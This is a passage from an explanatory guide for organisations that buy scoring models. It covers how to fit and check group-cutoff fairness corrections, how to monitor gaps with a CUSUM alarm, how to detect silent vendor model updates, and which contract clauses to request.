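A hypothetical American employer buys a test score, finds that it selects 30% of applicants under 40 and 21% of older ones, and wants to bring the gap within 4 points. The vendor supplies scores but does not use age as an input, so averaging would change nothing. Federal law lets the employer favour older applicants, and the employer has checked that state law does too. It has 5,000 past applicants in each age group.

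The employer should lower the cutoff for older applicants and keep the cutoff for everyone else unchanged. It fits the new cutoff on half its cases and tests it on the other half, where the margin of error is about 2.5 points. It should aim for a selection rate of about 29% for older applicants, because if it raised their rate only to 26%, the true gap between the groups could easily exceed 4 points.

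The answer is different for the lender with 1,500 applicants. Suppose it makes home loans in the United States, so it has to request applicants' race for monitoring but can't use race in decisions. It wants to close the 20-point gap in true positive rates, and its vendor supplies scores from a model with no race input. According to the table, a correction that uses labels only for fitting would suit this lender. But if the lender holds back half its cases for testing, that half contains only 250 qualified people from group A and 90 from group B, so the margin of error on the gap is 12 points. Rotating the test cases so that every applicant is used for testing once reduces the margin to about 8 points, which is still too wide.

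This lender should run the correction in the background while it collects more cases, and get legal advice about its purpose before using it. The lender could also consider lowering the cutoff for everyone, which needs no group labels. Lowering it enough to accept all the middle scorers would reduce the gap to 8 points. But if a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, the lender would lose 25 units instead of earning 200.

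### Checking the correction before launch

Buyers often neglect to check whether a correction worked. Das and colleagues analysed 4,212 discussion posts about fairness software and found that users generally lacked the expertise to do so.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, shows that setting cutoffs by group can widen a small gap in selection rates. He applied the group cutoff tool from the Fairlearn software to up to three models in each of eight evaluations, which covered areas including reoffending, income, lending, law school and healthcare. Two of the evaluations used the same law school data. The gap narrowed in nine of the 14 models that started with one above 20 points, but widened in three of the four that started below 5 points.

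All five failures in the first group depended on how he fitted or measured the correction:

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after | Gap before, remeasured | Gap after, remeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 | 0.714 | 0.385 | 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 | 0.714 | 0.202 | 0.163 |
| Census income, logistic regression | 0.301 | 0.348 | 0.301 | 0.114 |
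| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.302 | 0.373 | 0.302 | 0.078 |
| Student grades, random forest | 0.235 | 0.363 | 0.235 | 0.007 |

Narla measured the gap between the most and least selected groups, and tiny groups had distorted it in the first four rows. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one always has a selection rate of 0% or 100%, so it can determine the size of the gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test cases, the correction narrowed the gap for every COMPAS and census model.

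The random forest in the last row had memorised its training data, and the cutoffs had been fitted on the same data. Fitting them on held-out cases nearly eliminated the gap, although with only 395 students the exact figure is unreliable. Held-out fitting didn't help every model. It gave smaller improvements for the logistic regression and gradient boosting models on the student and healthcare data.

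There is weaker evidence that cutoffs harm models that are already nearly fair. The three gaps grew by only 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and all three came from lending data in which the groups were income bands or types of business. Still, when the original gap is this small, a correction can achieve little and may mostly fit noise.

A correction that narrows the gap between groups can also greatly change the predictions for everyone. In one lending test, a gradient boosting model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought that ratio close to 1, but it also raised the share of borrowers flagged as likely defaulters from under 4% to about 40% in every income band, although only 20% of borrowers in the data had defaulted. The original model had used an ordinary 0.5 cutoff. Part of the increase came from the tool's objective,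 balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight however rare defaults are.

Before launch, a buyer should therefore make these checks:

- Measure the original gap and its margin of error. If the gap is already within the buyer's tolerance, leave the model alone.
- Fit the correction on cases the vendor did not use for training, and test it on a separate set.
- Report the number of people in every group. Treat groups below 30 as too small to judge, not as fair. Even with 30 people, a selection rate near 30% has a margin of error of about 16 points.
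- Compare each group's selection rate and error rates before and after the correction, as well as the gap.
- Compare the corrected decisions with uncorrected ones that have the same objective. Otherwise, the buyer may blame the fairness correction for a change in the objective, or credit it with one.
- Run the same cases twice. Narla at first got different results from identical runs, because the Fairlearn tool makes some decisions at random and he hadn't fixed its random seed.

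### Monitoring after launch

A correction can stop working when the applicants change, even if the model doesn't. The simplest monitor checks each month's gap against a limit, but it may miss a small, lasting increase. A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over several months:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's gap − target − slack)

The slack keeps minor fluctuations from adding up. Narla uses a target of 0.10, a slack of 0.01 and an alarm level of 0.10. The target and slack sum to 0.11, so each month the total rises by the amount the gap exceeds 0.11 or falls by the amount it is below 0.11, but the total never goes below zero.

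| Month | Gap | Gap minus 0.11 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.13, alarm |

With 1,000 applicants per group each month and selection rates near 30%, the monthly margin of error is 4 points. The gaps in months 4 and 5 could each be due to chance, but four high months in a row are much harder to explain by chance.

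The right settings depend on how many people the buyer scores. Suppose the true gap stays at exactly 0.10. By a standard approximation, a buyer scoring 1,000 people per group each month would get a false alarm less than once in 60 years, while one scoring 100 would get one about every ten months. The smaller buyer should combine several months of data or raise the alarm level, though either change slows detection. Roy and colleagues tried CUSUM on error rates in clinical models and report both the time between false alarms and the delay in detection. A buyer should ask the vendor of any monitoring product for both figures.

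Narla tested his alarm only on simulated changes. It went off within two steps for nine of 21 corrected models, because their gaps had never fallen below 0.10. In six of those nine, tiny groups had distorted the measurement. For five others, it went off seven or eight steps after the simulated gap began to grow. It never went off for the remaining seven, most of which had small gaps throughout.

Monitoring error rates takes longer because the buyer has to wait for outcomes. COMPAS predicts reoffending over two years, so nobody can confirm a false positive until the two years have passed. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed the Broward County cases in date order and detected the racial gap in error rates less than a month after the first two-year outcomes arrived. By then the county would have been using the score for more than two years. A buyer should monitor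 selection rates and average scores from the first day, and add error rates as outcomes arrive.

### When the vendor changes the model

A model update can make a good correction harmful. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender accepts 47% of group B's middle scorers at random, which raises B's true positive rate to A's 64%. Suppose the vendor improves its model and 30 of B's 75 qualified middle scorers now get high scores. If the lender still accepts 47% of B's remaining middle scorers, B's rate rises to 73%, above A's. The lender now needs to accept only 12% of them to match A's rate.

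Vendors don't always announce updates. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only five documented a way for customers to stay on a fixed version, and at most four described changes in how existing versions behaved. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the company's published safety tests. The review doesn't cover vendors of credit scores or hiring tests, whose practices may differ.

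A buyer can detect many updates itself by saving a few hundred varied cases with their scores and sending the same cases again every week. With a conventional scoring model, any change in a score beyond rounding means that the vendor's system has changed. A language model's answers vary between runs, so the buyer has to repeat each case and compare how often each answer appears. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for "border inputs", on which a small change in the model is likely to change the output. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that works from outputs alone. A buyer can use the same idea by including many applicants near its cutoff in the saved cases.

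After an unannounced update, the buyer should go back to the old version if it can. If it logged the exact inputs for its reference set, it can then score those cases with the new version. Because it already knows many of their outcomes, it can measure the new gap and refit the correction in days instead of waiting for new loans to mature. It should first ask whether the vendor trained the new version on any of those cases. It should also restart the CUSUM total at zero.

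If the old version is gone, the buyer should suspend the correction and have staff decide cases near the cutoff until it has retested the model. Keeping the old correction is risky even if overall accuracy has improved, as the lender's example shows.

### What to put in the contract

A buyer has the most leverage before it signs, and it remains liable for discrimination afterwards. It should ask for:

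- finely graded scores as well as decisions, with a version number on each score
- written notice before any change to the model, time to test the new version, and the right to keep or return to the old one
- a test account that accepts the buyer's own cases and altered copies of them, with permission to fit a correction to the scores
- counts of the training data by group and outcome, the source and dates of the outcome records, and a list of the cases the vendor held back for testing

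Permission to test the model needs to be explicit. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restricted benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on building competing products.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) cover much of this list. They are voluntary and written for public buyers, but a private buyer can copy them. They require the supplier to test the system in the buyer's environment on request, build in automatic logging, and document the system's accuracy for specific groups. The supplier must also hand over its datasets on request, although the parties can agree to exclude some. The buyer may audit the system once a year and after any substantial modification.

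These clauses define a substantial modification much as the AI Act does, so many updates don't qualify. The lender's vendor could improve its scores without meeting that definition, so the buyer should add a clause requiring the vendor to announce every update. The Commission also offers a lighter set of clauses for systems that aren't high-risk. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises this set for including no default terms on audits or corrective action. A buyer should start from the high-risk version even if the law doesn't class its system as high-risk.

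*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to have contracts that let them evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter. Vendors must give them the access and time to do it. When agencies run independent tests, they must use data they have defined themselves, which the vendor should not be able to see. This rule is useful for any buyer, because a vendor that has the test cases can tune its model to pass them. The memo also encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one performs badly, and to consider requiring notice of new features.

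In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, proposed a stricter clause for language models. The clause would require advance notice of material changes and give the government the right to evaluate the model, according to PubKGroup (2026). Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the proposal replaced a March draft that industry had opposed. The proposal's "unbiased AI" terms concern truthfulness and political neutrality, so a buyer worried about bias by race or sex would need to add its own limit on differences in the model's results between groups.

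The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* has separate clauses on fairness, training data, testing, logging and audits. The testing clause is optional, but a buyer that plans to correct a model's scores should keep it.
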